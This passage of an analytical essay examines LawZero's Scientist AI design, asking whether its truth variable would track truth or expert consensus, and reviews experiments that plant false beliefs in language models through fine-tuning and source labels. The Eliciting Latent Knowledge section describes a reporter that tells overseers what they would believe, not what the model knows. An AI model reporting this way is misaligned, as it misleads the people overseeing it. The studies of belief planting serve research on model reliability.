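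The argument establishes that the information is there in principle, but not that a network could learn both tasks well with the resources needed for one. A language model produces the probabilities of all possible next tokens in a single step, while this construction requires a separate query for each token. Bengio and colleagues believe that the same architectures, data and computing power would be enough, but they describe this as a requirement for engineers to meet and have not tested it.

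### What the accuracy argument assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor accurate if it approaches the posterior, understands questions in the intended sense and is epistemically cautious. Epistemic caution means that the Predictor is very rarely confident when the exact posterior is not. The definition uses a threshold, ρ. The Predictor fails on a question if its answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the exact posterior is more than ρ away from that same end. With ρ = 0.1, some cases look like this:

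| Predictor's answer | Exact posterior | Failure of caution? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.80 | yes |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | yes |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | no, because the posterior is nearly as confident |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | no, because the answer is far off but not confident |

A Predictor is epistemically cautious if the share of users' questions on which it fails falls to zero as training continues, for every value of ρ. It may still fail on some rare questions. The definition compares the Predictor only with the posterior, not with the facts. If the exact posterior gives a false claim a probability of 0.98, a Predictor that answers 0.97 still counts as epistemically cautious, even though the claim is false.

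The proof that the Predictor becomes cautious is short. A failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between the Predictor's answer and the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough training, the share of questions with a gap of any given size falls to zero, so the share of failures must also fall to zero. The proof is valid, but it depends almost entirely on this assumption of convergence, and experiments are needed to find out whether a real network would converge in this way.

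Convergence makes the Predictor only as good as the posterior, so the argument also needs a good posterior. Bengio and colleagues require the data to be informative, meaning that as records accumulate, they come to reveal as much about the causes at work in the world as everything observable would. The prior must also cover at least one correct causal model, and nobody may have selected the data to mislead.

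The old belief that stress causes ulcers shows why the training data must be informative. A training set from 1975 would have contained thousands of statements by doctors supporting that belief. It would also have contained enough to explain why the doctors agreed, since they had read the same textbooks. If it included observations of bacteria in patients' stomachs, the exact posterior might have given infection a fair probability even though almost every doctor rejected it. Without such observations, even a perfect Predictor would probably have made the same mistake as the doctors. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They call a Predictor honest if it reports the posterior without trying to influence anyone, and the posterior can be wrong if the data are too thin or the prior is bad. They describe what happens with enough data and computing power, but do not estimate how much would be enough.

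Some claims are about things nobody can observe, such as whether the author of the Society's page believes it. The prior and the records still determine an exact posterior for such a claim. If the Predictor's answers are within 0.03 of the posterior, an answer of 0.06 shows that the posterior is below 0.1. From this, a user would learn how far the records support the claim that the author is sincere, which is the most any listener can learn from a speaker's words and circumstances.

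The intended sense of a question can be hard to identify, even for the Society's claim. In general relativity, an object at rest on the ground accelerates upward at about 9.8 m/s² relative to one in free fall, so a physicist could accept the sentence on that reading, but the Society means that a flat Earth is speeding up through space. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to express any remaining doubt about the meaning as uncertainty rather than answer confidently on the wrong reading. They assume that enough contextualised data will make this possible, partly because language models already handle language well.

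### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio and colleagues state what contextualisation must achieve but do not give an algorithm for it. Such an algorithm would have to identify the speaker in unsigned pages and nested quotations, and decide which reported figures are measurements. A language model might do much of this work, but its mistakes would then enter the records.

The paper also reports no trained system. LawZero announced it on 2 July in a press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and mentions experiments that could test them. Bengio and colleagues propose checking, for example, whether a Predictor gives the same answer when a question is paraphrased or translated, and whether it keeps "X is true" separate from "someone said X" on subjects where it has seen almost nothing but people's claims.

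In November 2026, *Research*, LawZero's list of its own work, included no prototype. This is weak evidence that none existed, since the list also left out the July paper. The list did include one set of experiments, in which researchers altered the internal activity of existing language models and asked the models which sentence had been affected, but these did not involve a Predictor or contextualised data.

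LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. Canada is contributing 150 million Canadian dollars to the project and Germany 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional book excerpt from November 2026.

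Bengio and colleagues do not intend to build the final Predictor from an existing language model, because their safety argument relies on training with contextualised data. But they suggest training an existing model further on contextualised data with their own loss, and measuring whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. This should cost far less than training a large system from scratch, and it could show whether marking who said what helps a model reject a claim that most of its sources repeat.

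## Whether the truth variable would really track truth

Scientist AI's answers help only if the trained network gives factual syntax the meaning the user has in mind. A column headed "blood type" in a hospital database might hold laboratory results or what patients told the receptionist. Most entries would be the same either way, so a glance down the column would not show which it held.

The latent variable named "Stress causes most stomach ulcers" could be ambiguous in the same way. LawZero intends a truth reading, in which the variable's value depends on what causes ulcers. A network might instead learn a consensus reading, in which the value depends on what well-informed people believe about ulcers. Informed people are right about most checked claims, so the two readings would give the same answer to almost every question developers could mark. The consensus reading is wrong only where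 informed people are wrong, so it would be harder to detect than the mirror-image solution in Dawid and Skene's method. That solution gets every answer wrong, so a single known answer can expose it.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Latent knowledge here means something a network has worked out internally but that may not appear in its answers. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

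A network called the predictor learns to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions by the vault's machinery. A program then searches for actions after which the predicted video shows the diamond in its place. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and cover the lens with a photograph of it, and the predicted video would still look perfect. But the predictor may well represent the theft internally, because it has to track the thief to predict what the camera will show.

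The builders therefore train another network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's activations. People supply the training answers, which are reliable only in cases they understand. Two kinds of reporter would match those answers. A direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's own representation of the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer.

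| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer a person would supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and covers the lens with a photograph | no | yes | yes |

If the training data included the photograph case, the person would give the wrong answer, and training would push the reporter towards the human simulator. Leaving such cases out avoids that, but then nothing in the data favours the direct translator over the human simulator.

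Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to the idea that training might settle on the direct translator because it is simpler. A direct translator has to convert the predictor's representation of the world into human terms, and the conversion becomes more complicated the more that representation differs from ours. A model of what a person would conclude need not become more complicated as that difference grows.

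In Scientist AI, the factual observations would play the same role as people's answers about the diamond. A network that learned the truth reading would resemble the direct translator, while one that learned the consensus reading would be a human simulator that imitates a well-informed person. Truth probes could also learn the consensus reading when people label the training statements.

### Why LawZero expects the right meaning

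In the vault example, nobody knows which part of the predictor represents the diamond. Bengio told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that Scientist AI differs from that predictor because its latent variables are sentences in ordinary language. A sentence takes its meaning from words that also appear in many other sentences the network has processed. If the network has learned "bacteria", "cause" and "ulcer" from thousands of records, it could interpret "Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers" even if no record stated that as a fact.

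The main argument for the truth reading is that a few facts let a model predict many records. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will usually give a central role to properties of the world other than communication acts. They call this factual latent dominance. If bacteria cause most ulcers, that one fact helps explain what biopsies show, why ulcers stop coming back after a course of antibiotics, and why doctors in many countries changed their minds. A model without the fact needs a separate explanation for each. Doctors' beliefs about ulcers affect what they write and prescribe, but not whether an antibiotic works.

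Facts also constrain one another in a way that reports of speech do not. "Smith wrote that bacteria cause ulcers" and "Jones wrote that they do not" can both be accurate records, but Smith and Jones cannot both be right. If new evidence changes the probability of one factual claim, the model has to adjust others to stay consistent, so a wrong value for one claim tends to cause problems for related claims.

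Bengio and colleagues make a related argument, which they call semantic anchoring, about what the sentence means. The same words name the latent variable and appear inside the communication acts that assert it, so the network saves space by learning one representation for both. That representation has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements, and whatever the claim implies or contradicts. A hidden meaning that differed from the ordinary one would need extra description, and it would have to predict the data better to offset the added length.

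Logic alone would rule out some variables that track consensus instead of truth. Suppose one specialist believes that a drug is safe and that it works, another believes only that it is safe, and a third believes only that it works. Most of them believe it is safe and most believe it works, but only one believes both. A variable that meant "most specialists believe this" would mark "the drug is safe" and "the drug works" as true, but "the drug is safe and works" as false. Training that removes inconsistencies should penalise that. It would not penalise a variable that tracked the consensus if all the specialists shared one coherent theory, just as the consistency test for truth probes cannot rule out that a probe is tracking a character with coherent beliefs.

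Bengio and colleagues add that the Explainer's sentences affect the final answer, so an explanation that sounds right but does not support its conclusion should raise the training loss.

### What LawZero concedes

Bengio and colleagues present these arguments as support for premises that experiments must still test. They also say that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network could hold beliefs that never appear as sentences. At the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. Bengio pointed to the risk that the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He had arguments that it should not, but he could not completely rule it out.

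In the same talk, he made the narrower promise that, with enough data and computing power, people could trust the system whenever it was confident, though it might withhold some of what it had learned. He argued that training uses only statements whose truth is certain, so the system learns to recognise what follows from the evidence. At worst, it would report only the conclusions people would also reach. But a human simulator fits the same training statements, since informed people accept proofs and program outputs too. The simulator would also be confident about claims that informed people wrongly accept. The promise therefore holds only for a system that has already learned the truth reading.

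In a separate argument about safety, the 2026 paper says that a shift in the meaning of one sentence cannot cause a catastrophe by itself, and it treats many shifts that all favour the same harmful outcome as very unlikely. This may reassure someone worried about a hidden plot, but it does not help a patient who asks what causes ulcers, because a single shift is enough to give her the wrong answer.

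Bengio and colleagues count any property of the world other than a communication act as factual, including people's mental states. What specialists believe about ulcers is therefore a factual variable too, and it is a closer cause of what they write than the ulcers are. A good world model would probably contain one variable for the cause of ulcers and another for specialists' opinion. Compression explains why it would contain both, but it doesn't determine which one the network uses when a user writes "Stress causes most stomach ulcers". To learn which to use, the network needs records in factual syntax on which the two differ.

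### Two disagreements in fifty

An invented example shows how much such records could contribute. Suppose the training data include measurements that bear on 50 claims, all recorded in factual syntax, and that informed people are right about 48 of them and wrong about two. Each reading assigns a probability of 0.95 to the result it predicts and 0.05 to the opposite result.

On the 48 claims, both readings predict the same results, so the records favour neither. On each of the other two, the record is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable under the truth reading. The total evidence for the truth reading is

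2 × log₂(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 8.5 bits

Each bit doubles the odds, so the two records together favour the truth reading by 361 to 1.

Each extra bit of description halves a reading's prior probability, so a consensus reading that was 8.5 bits shorter, about the length of one character in a text file, would cancel all of that evidence. The consensus reading might well be shorter, because most of the data are communication acts and the network needs a model of informed opinion to predict them. It could also be longer, since it has to specify who counts as informed. Nobody has measured the difference in a real network.

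The last column of the table shows the probability the system would give a new disputed claim, assuming that the Predictor keeps both readings and averages their probabilities. The truth reading gives the claim a probability of 0.10, and the consensus reading gives it 0.97.

| How much shorter the consensus reading is | Probability of the truth reading | Answer on the disputed claim |
|---|---|---|
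| 0 bits | 0.997 | 0.10 |
| 5 bits | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 8.5 bits | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 10 bits | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 20 bits | 0.0003 | 0.97 |

More measurements would help only if they contradicted what informed people believed. Three more of these would add 12.7 bits. Another 5,000 that confirmed those beliefs would add nothing, because both readings predict them. Better instruments would also help. If the original two measurements were 99% reliable instead of 95%, they would provide 13.3 bits instead of 8.5.

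Builders could look for such data in dated statements by experts that a later measurement overturned, or in forecasts that specialists wrote down before a trial's results came out. Such data is easier to get from faulty computer programs. Programmers often write comments saying what they think their code will do, and a builder can run the code to see what it does. A builder could collect millions of cases in which the two differ.

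With enough cases like these, the evidence would count strongly against a simple consensus reading. If there were a million measured claims and informed people were wrong about 4% of them, as in the example, that evidence would come to about 170,000 bits. This is the best case for LawZero's reply, which always assumes enough data.

Even that would not rule out a mixed reading, in which the variable means "true" for subjects that people measure and "informed people believe it" for everything else. This reading would predict every measurement exactly as well as the truth reading does, so a billion more measurements would provide no evidence against it. Only its extra length counts against it, because it needs a rule for when to switch between the two meanings. If the rule took 15 bits, the prior would favour the truth reading by about 33,000 to 1. But a neural network might learn the rule very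 easily, since measured claims tend to contain numbers, units or program code that distinguish them from the rest.

Communication acts could also pull the network towards the consensus reading. Suppose informed people wrongly assert a claim, and the Explainer offers only the explanation it must include, the claim itself. The assertion might have a probability of 0.9 if the variable means "informed people believe it", which makes its value "yes", but only 0.2 if it means "it is true", which makes its value "no". Each independent assertion then favours the consensus reading by log₂(0.9/0.2) ≈ 2.2 bits, and four of them outweigh the two measurements. The size of this effect would depend on the training loss. It should disappear if the Explainer also offered "Most specialists believe this" as a separate sentence, because either reading could then account for the assertion. Builders might therefore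 want to require that sentence too.

### Who decides what counts as a fact

The factual observations can correct the consensus only if they were not already chosen to agree with it. LawZero records scientific theories as communication acts but lists the link between smoking and lung cancer as a fact. In his talk, Bengio counted even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

The smoking claim is true, but no instrument measures it directly, so researchers inferred it from many studies of who smoked and who fell ill. Under the rule in Bengio's talk, the studies' conclusions would enter as communication acts, and the system would have to infer the effect of smoking. Entering the conclusion directly as a fact saves effort and does no harm in this case, but the reason for admitting it is a problem. If a claim qualifies because informed people agree on it, the factual records will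 never contradict informed people, even where those people are wrong. The 8.5 bits in the example would then fall to zero, however many facts the builders added.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested nearly this for a rough early version. Language models would label who said what and produce a set of verified facts, limited at first to "things that 99.9% of people would agree with". Bengio said this was the plan. Such a version could test whether the training works at all, but it would be a poor test of whether the system had learned to use the truth variable to represent truth.

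Wiblin also objected to the idea of a database of verified facts. He said it would alarm people trained in the humanities, because the most interesting subjects are also the most contested. Bengio replied that computer-checked proofs and program outputs are hard to dispute, and that scientific data could have their own syntax, which would record that someone observed a result. He added that engineers would classify whole sources, such as a database, so nobody would have to rule on individual statements.

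Classifying whole sources is a good answer to the problem of agreement, because a database of instrument readings includes surprising results, even those that experts would have rejected. But how well this works depends on which sources the engineers accept. If they accepted an encyclopedia or a textbook as verified, they would treat its authors' shared mistakes as facts.

Bengio also expected a small percentage of errors to make little difference, which is right if the errors are random. If 4% of the fifty records in the example were wrong at random, the expected evidence for the truth reading would fall only from 8.5 to 7.8 bits. But 4% of fifty is two records, and if the errors fell on the two claims that informed people get wrong, because a curator had "corrected" the surprising results, the 8.5 bits would instead favour the consensus reading.

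Wiblin asked whether the system could learn without any verified facts, and Bengio said that it could not. He said these facts serve mainly to teach the network the syntax for properties of the world, so whether some theorem is true hardly matters to a question about psychology. The network can learn the syntax from a theorem. But every mathematician who has read the proof accepts the theorem, so the network cannot learn from it that the syntax means "true" rather than "accepted by those who know".

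### Intentions and values

Some claims can't be settled by any measurement. Suppose a company director tells investors that the firm is sound, and it collapses a month later. There is a fact about whether he believed what he said, but nobody can observe it. The system estimates whether he believed it on the truth reading, and whether well-informed observers think he did on the consensus reading.

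Records of what he did can help separate the two readings, but only if the observers formed their opinion without knowing what the records show. A bank record might show that he sold his own shares the day before. If the observers also knew about the sale, both readings would shift in the same direction. Courts and journalists sometimes uncover such evidence years later, but these cases are rare compared with the number of claims people make about one another's motives.

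Wiblin raised a version of this worry with Bengio in the 80,000 Hours interview, asking whether what the system learns from mathematics and the hard sciences would carry over to psychology and politics. Bengio replied that if it didn't, the system would have low confidence there, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. He preferred that to the overconfidence of current models, especially on questions about safety.

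His reply fits the middle of the table above, where the readings have similar weight and the answer on the disputed claim is 0.54, but not the bottom row. In that row, the system has almost settled on the consensus reading and gives the disputed claim 0.97, with no sign that anything is wrong. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor not to rule out the intended meaning unless the data justify it, but they assume that training will achieve this.

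Keeping every plausible reading open also has a drawback. If the system always gave substantial weight to the consensus reading, its answers would stay near the middle whenever the evidence contradicted the experts, which is when a user would most want more than the experts' opinion. The interview summary in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026) mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be so technically solid in practice, but it doesn't name them or give their reasons.

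Moral claims raise a further difficulty because philosophers disagree about whether a sentence such as "Torture is wrong" can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues avoid taking a side by recording that a particular person said the sentence, a claim that everyone can accept is either true or false. They limit their accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value. Even if moral claims have one, they say, the system is no more guaranteed to find the moral truth than human scientists are.

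This is a reasonable limit, but the builders still have to decide whether "Torture is wrong" counts as a claim. If it does, the network will have a variable for it and return a probability. No measurement can distinguish "Torture is wrong" from "Most people think torture is wrong", so the network will settle on the simpler reading. A user who received a probability of 0.98 could easily mistake a summary of opinion for a discovery about morality. She would do better to ask what share of people in a given country think torture is wrong, because she could check the answer against a survey.

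### When every source is wrong

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin pointed out that current language models mostly reject conspiracy theories, even though many people repeat them. Bengio agreed, provided that the model is not playing the role of someone who believes them. He was more concerned about biases that most people share, which he said current models reproduce. He thought Scientist AI would be less likely to repeat these biases because its explanation of what people say has to fit everything else it has learned.

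That reply works only when something else in the records conflicts with the bias. If most people believed that drivers from one town were dangerous, accident records could show otherwise, and the system could explain the belief as prejudice. But a 1975 training set with no observations of stomach bacteria would contain nothing that conflicts with the shared belief, so the reply fails there even if the variable means exactly what LawZero intends.

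The system could therefore give the same wrong answer for two reasons. It may understand the question correctly but lack evidence, or it may have plenty of evidence but report informed opinion instead of the truth. A user in 1975 could not have told which from the answer alone, but the difference would appear when new evidence arrived. Suppose the system gives the stress theory a probability of 0.90, and a trial then finds that ulcers rarely return after antibiotics, a result 30 times as probable if the theory is false as if it is true. If the variable tracks truth, the odds fall from 9 to 0.3 and the probability drops to 0.23. If it tracks consensus, the probability stays near 0.90 until the specialists change their minds, which may take years.

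### Tests of what the variable means

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests that builders of the system could run. To check factual latent dominance, they would examine the Explainer's explanations and compare answers to factual and communication-act queries about the same claim in different contexts. If the probability that bacteria cause ulcers was high when the system was explaining laboratory reports but low when it was explaining posts on a forum about stress, the variable would be tracking what speakers say rather than whether the claim is true.

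To check the variable's meaning, they propose minimal pairs, which are queries that differ in only one respect, such as a Flat Earth Society claim and the report that the Society made it. A system that gave both a high probability would have confused truth with assertion. They would also repeat queries in paraphrase and translation, and check that the system respects contradiction and entailment. Respecting entailment means never giving a claim a higher probability than something it implies.

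These tests would catch crude failures, but a variable that coherently tracked what informed people believe, rather than what is true, could pass most of them. For example, informed people reject the Flat Earth in every language and know that the Society asserts it. As with truth probes, the test needs claims that informed people got wrong, and a further query about what those people believed. The table gives hypothetical answers from two systems trained only on text and observations from before 1975.

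| Query | Truth reading | Consensus reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stress causes most stomach ulcers. | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| A 1975 textbook states that stress causes most stomach ulcers. | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Most specialists in 1975 believe that stress causes most stomach ulcers. | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Stress causes most stomach ulcers, given a trial in which antibiotics prevented most relapses. | 0.09 | 0.96 |

The textbook query cannot distinguish the systems. The query about specialists helps, because if its answers matched the factual answers on many claims, that would suggest the truth variable tracks consensus. The trial is an even better test because it changes the evidence about ulcers but not most specialists' opinions.

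Bengio suggested in his talk that the meaning of the latent variables could also be checked against an ordinary language model's output. This could show whether the system uses "ulcer" and "cause" in their usual senses. It would be a bad guide to whether the system's answers are true, because an ordinary model has learned largely from what people say. On a claim that most informed people get wrong, a system whose truth variable really tracked truth should give a different answer from the ordinary model.

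The proposed test on subjects the system knows mostly from people's claims bears on the mixed reading. Builders could give the system factual observations from physics and computing but withhold all the measured results from medicine, leaving only what doctors and patients said. They could then ask about the medical claims in factual syntax, with some of the measurements as context, and compare the answers with the withheld results, paying most attention to claims that most doctors had got wrong.

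## Experiments that label false claims and sources in training data

LawZero's contextualisation step relies on labels that record who said what. Nobody appears to have tested such labels with the kind of training LawZero proposes. But several groups have trained ordinary language models on false claims with warnings attached, or on text labelled with its source, and measured how the models used what they had learned.

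### What counts as believing a claim

Most of these studies use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to plant false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the claim were true. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the mixture.

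A model may repeat a sentence from its training without using it in any other way. Slocum and colleagues therefore define belief by three measurable properties, and their definition doesn't depend on whether a model has beliefs in the human sense.

| Property | How they tested it |
|---|---|
| Generality | Ask for code for a smart oven, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, and see which temperature the answer assumes |
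| Robustness | Tell the model that its training included something false, or have a second model argue against the claim |
| Internal representation | Check whether a truth probe classifies the claim as true |

Researchers planted 24 false claims in training data, ranging from plausible news to obvious errors. Most of the claims passed all three kinds of test. Longer reasoning did not help models much in rejecting the false claims. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

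Claims that contradicted basic knowledge held up less consistently across tests. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. When asked to find the errors in a text, however, it identified the law as false, so whether it "believed" the claim depends on the test used.

The probes were also less informative than they first seemed. When the researchers put a false claim in the model's instructions instead of training on it, the model used the claim in tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. An ordinary truth probe still classified most such claims as true. The researchers also trained a stricter probe to separate planted falsehoods from true statements. When tested on claims it had not seen, this probe detected all but the most plausible of those planted by fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues caution that it may have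 detected the style of the artificial documents rather than the model's disbelief.

Direct questions can exaggerate belief too. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matched truthful ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents gave the false answer 95.8 to 100% of the time. In a game where a fixed rule turned factual answers into a choice of card, the false training raised choices of the card matching the false answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A high belief score from direct questions is therefore much weaker evidence of what a model will do than of what it will answer.

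### Warnings beside a false claim

Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, tested whether a warning stops a model from believing a false claim. They fine-tuned models on documents that flagged six made-up claims as false. The models' average belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6% after training. Documents without the flags raised it to 92.4%, so the flags reduced the increase by only about 4%.

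Models learned the negation when it was part of the claim's own sentence, as in "did not win", but not when it came in a separate warning.

One possible reason for the difference is how next-token prediction works. Suppose every document about an invented race opens with a warning that the story is false, then reports that the winner was Marlow. Training rewards the model for predicting the name "Marlow", which it could do after learning either that Marlow won or only that these documents say so. If both versions of the model give "Marlow" a probability of 0.9 in these documents, they have the same loss on that name.

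| What the model has learned | Loss on "Marlow" in a flagged document | Loss on the real winner's name in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow won | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Stories with a warning say that Marlow won, but someone else did | 0.11 | 0.11 |

If the training set contains only flagged documents, the last column never affects the loss, so training does not favor the second version. The network will learn whichever version is easier. The same problem arises with Scientist AI's truth variable, which can be read as either truth or consensus.

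"Marlow did not win" changes the words that the model has to predict. A model that had learned that Marlow won would predict "won" after his name, and each wrong prediction would increase its training loss. A separate warning leaves the false sentence unchanged, so the model still has to predict every word of it.

On this account, the training data must not only label a claim as false but also contain text that would read differently if the claim were true, such as a report of who really won. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training models on falsehoods that are explicitly labeled as false and each paired with a correction. The results of Mayne and colleagues suggest that any benefit would have to come mostly from the corrections.

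Labelling individual claims would also miss what a document implies. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models generated statements that people had been arrested for arson even when they had not retained the posts' inflated number of arrests. The misleading wording had this effect even when the researchers kept the number in the training text at 24, so correcting only the number would not have removed the false impression.

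### Learning which sources to trust

Labels can change what a model learns if it has first seen what they indicate. The clearest demonstration is *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023). The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. Other training documents, called definitions, stated who an alias stood for. Each definition carried one of two tags, both random six-character strings.

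| Tag | What the definition states | What the questions and answers show |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | xyz was a queen |
| Unreliable | abc is Socrates | abc lived in the United Kingdom |

In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. The text did not say which tag was reliable, so the model could learn this only by comparing separate documents.

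In the second stage, the researchers gave the model new aliases and definitions, with no questions or answers to check them against. They then asked it about the new aliases. Over 20 repetitions, the model made slightly more use of definitions with the reliable tag, and the difference was statistically significant. It had predicted the words of both kinds of definition about equally well during training, so it had not memorised one kind better.

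Contextualisation in its simplest form needs tags whose effect carries over to claims the model has no other way to check, and these tags did that. They worked because they helped the model predict the answers in the first stage. When the researchers made each tag right only half the time, the model stopped distinguishing between the tags.

They also found that the model can rely too heavily on a tag. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on a wrong definition with the reliable tag than on a correct one with the unreliable tag, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the wrong definition and supported the correct one. A source could exploit this by being accurate about small things and then lying about an important one.

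"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training text. A source that repeats a common misconception would get the good tag if most other documents repeated it too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to trust conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings in this way.

Two other results make the effect look less dependable. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions that carried a completely new tag than with those that carried the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. The effect was also present but weak in a much smaller model that they trained from scratch on a simple task with numbers. Among the pretrained Pythia models, it first became noticeable at a billion parameters and grew with size, perhaps because larger models have learned more of the facts needed to tell a good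 definition from a bad one.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried the words "is" and "is not" as the two tags, without the first stage. The model learned the "is" definitions better when tested on the name behind an alias, but not when tested on details such as where the person had lived. Even plain negation had a mixed effect, although the words stood in for a tag and may not have read like normal English.

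#### Credible names and repeated claims

Slocum and colleagues found no comparable effect of a source's reputation. The model adopted false claims to the same extent whether they rewrote its training documents to feature well-known people and institutions, fictional ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower the model's belief in the claims on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

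The two results are compatible. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, every document supported the same false claim, so a famous name did not help the model predict which documents were right. In the experiment with tags, the reliable tag did help the model predict this. A model may well learn to trust a source that has proved useful in its training data without giving extra weight to one that only looks respectable.

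In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models prompts containing conflicting claims and found that the models preferred information from institutions such as governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. A system that weighed testimony properly would first check whether the repetitions were independent.

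#### Whether the model remembers who said it

The experiment with tags also shows how trusting a source can differ from keeping a record of what it said. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which tag had accompanied an alias's definition, using the model's activations while it answered a question about that alias. With their standard word order, the classifier could not identify the tag. The model had probably not recalled the source and then judged whether to trust it. Instead, it seems to have absorbed claims from the reliable source more strongly during training.

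Scientist AI is supposed to keep claims connected to their sources, so that a new explanation of a source changes the probability of every claim that rests on it. A judge who learns that a witness was bribed can similarly discount everything the witness said. A model that has kept the claims but lost their connection to the source cannot easily make this correction.

Language models have difficulty connecting information across documents. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned models on documents that described how a fictional chatbot behaves, then tested whether the models would behave that way when prompted with the chatbot's name. The models did worse when they had to combine a document describing the chatbot with another that gave it an alias. Discounting a claim because of its source often requires the same step, since the evidence against the source may be in one document and the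 claim in another.

### Website names in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of next-token training. Two studies added source labels at this stage, so they are closer to LawZero's plan to train from scratch. Both found benefits, but neither was designed to measure whether the model learned to tell true claims from false ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies that gave details such as a person's birthday and employer. One-eighth of the training text described people who each appeared 100 times during training. The rest was "junk", biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once.

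The junk data reduced the model's capacity for the useful biographies by up to a factor of 20. Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography cut that reduction to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to adding "wikipedia.org" to the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can learn on their own which websites are rich in knowledge.

But the junk biographies were as true as the useful ones and differed only in being rarer, so the token marked text that was worth memorising because it would come up again. When the researchers filled the same seven-eighths of the training text with repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, the model learned the useful biographies as well as it had without any junk. Popular myths are also repeated often, so by this measure a website that repeated one would count as a rich source of knowledge.

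In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a model on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. They tested the model on ten sets of questions, including TruthfulQA.

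| Training of a model with 1.6 billion parameters | Average score on ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| 160 billion tokens, no website names | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| 160 billion tokens, names for the first 90% | 56.7 | 38.5 |
| 240 billion tokens, no website names | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| 160 billion tokens selected for quality, no website names | 56.0 | 37.8 |

The model trained with website names matched the average score of one trained on 50% more text. Its TruthfulQA score rose by 3.3 points, but more text or better text without names raised the score by 2.6 points. Most of the gain could therefore reflect a generally better model, rather than website names helping it avoid popular errors. The researchers also trained each model only once.

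When Gao and colleagues replaced each name with its own random string, the average score was again 56.7, so the names did not have to be meaningful. They conclude that the labels mainly help by grouping documents that belong together. Grouping is enough for a model to learn what a website's pages have in common, including whether the site's claims tend to fit the rest of the text. The result does not show that the model learns to treat those claims as more or less likely to be true.

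After training, putting a website's name at the start of a question could change the model's answer. On a test of common-sense knowledge, the model scored 54.7% with no name, 60.9% with factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% with boards.4chan.org, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. Invented websites with suitable names also helped. These results fit the hypothesis that models group similar speakers, since the model can infer from the name which kind of page to continue.

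Gao and colleagues also tried using website names throughout training, without the final stage of plain documents. The average score fell to 50.3 when they tested this model without names, because it had only learned to predict what a particular website would say and was unfamiliar with questions that had no source attached. Queries to Scientist AI in factual syntax also have no source attached. Gao and colleagues' remedy was to end training with ordinary unattributed text. Contextualisation rules this out, so Bengio and colleagues rely on the required truth variables to give the system practice with such queries.

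### Labels that state the false claim

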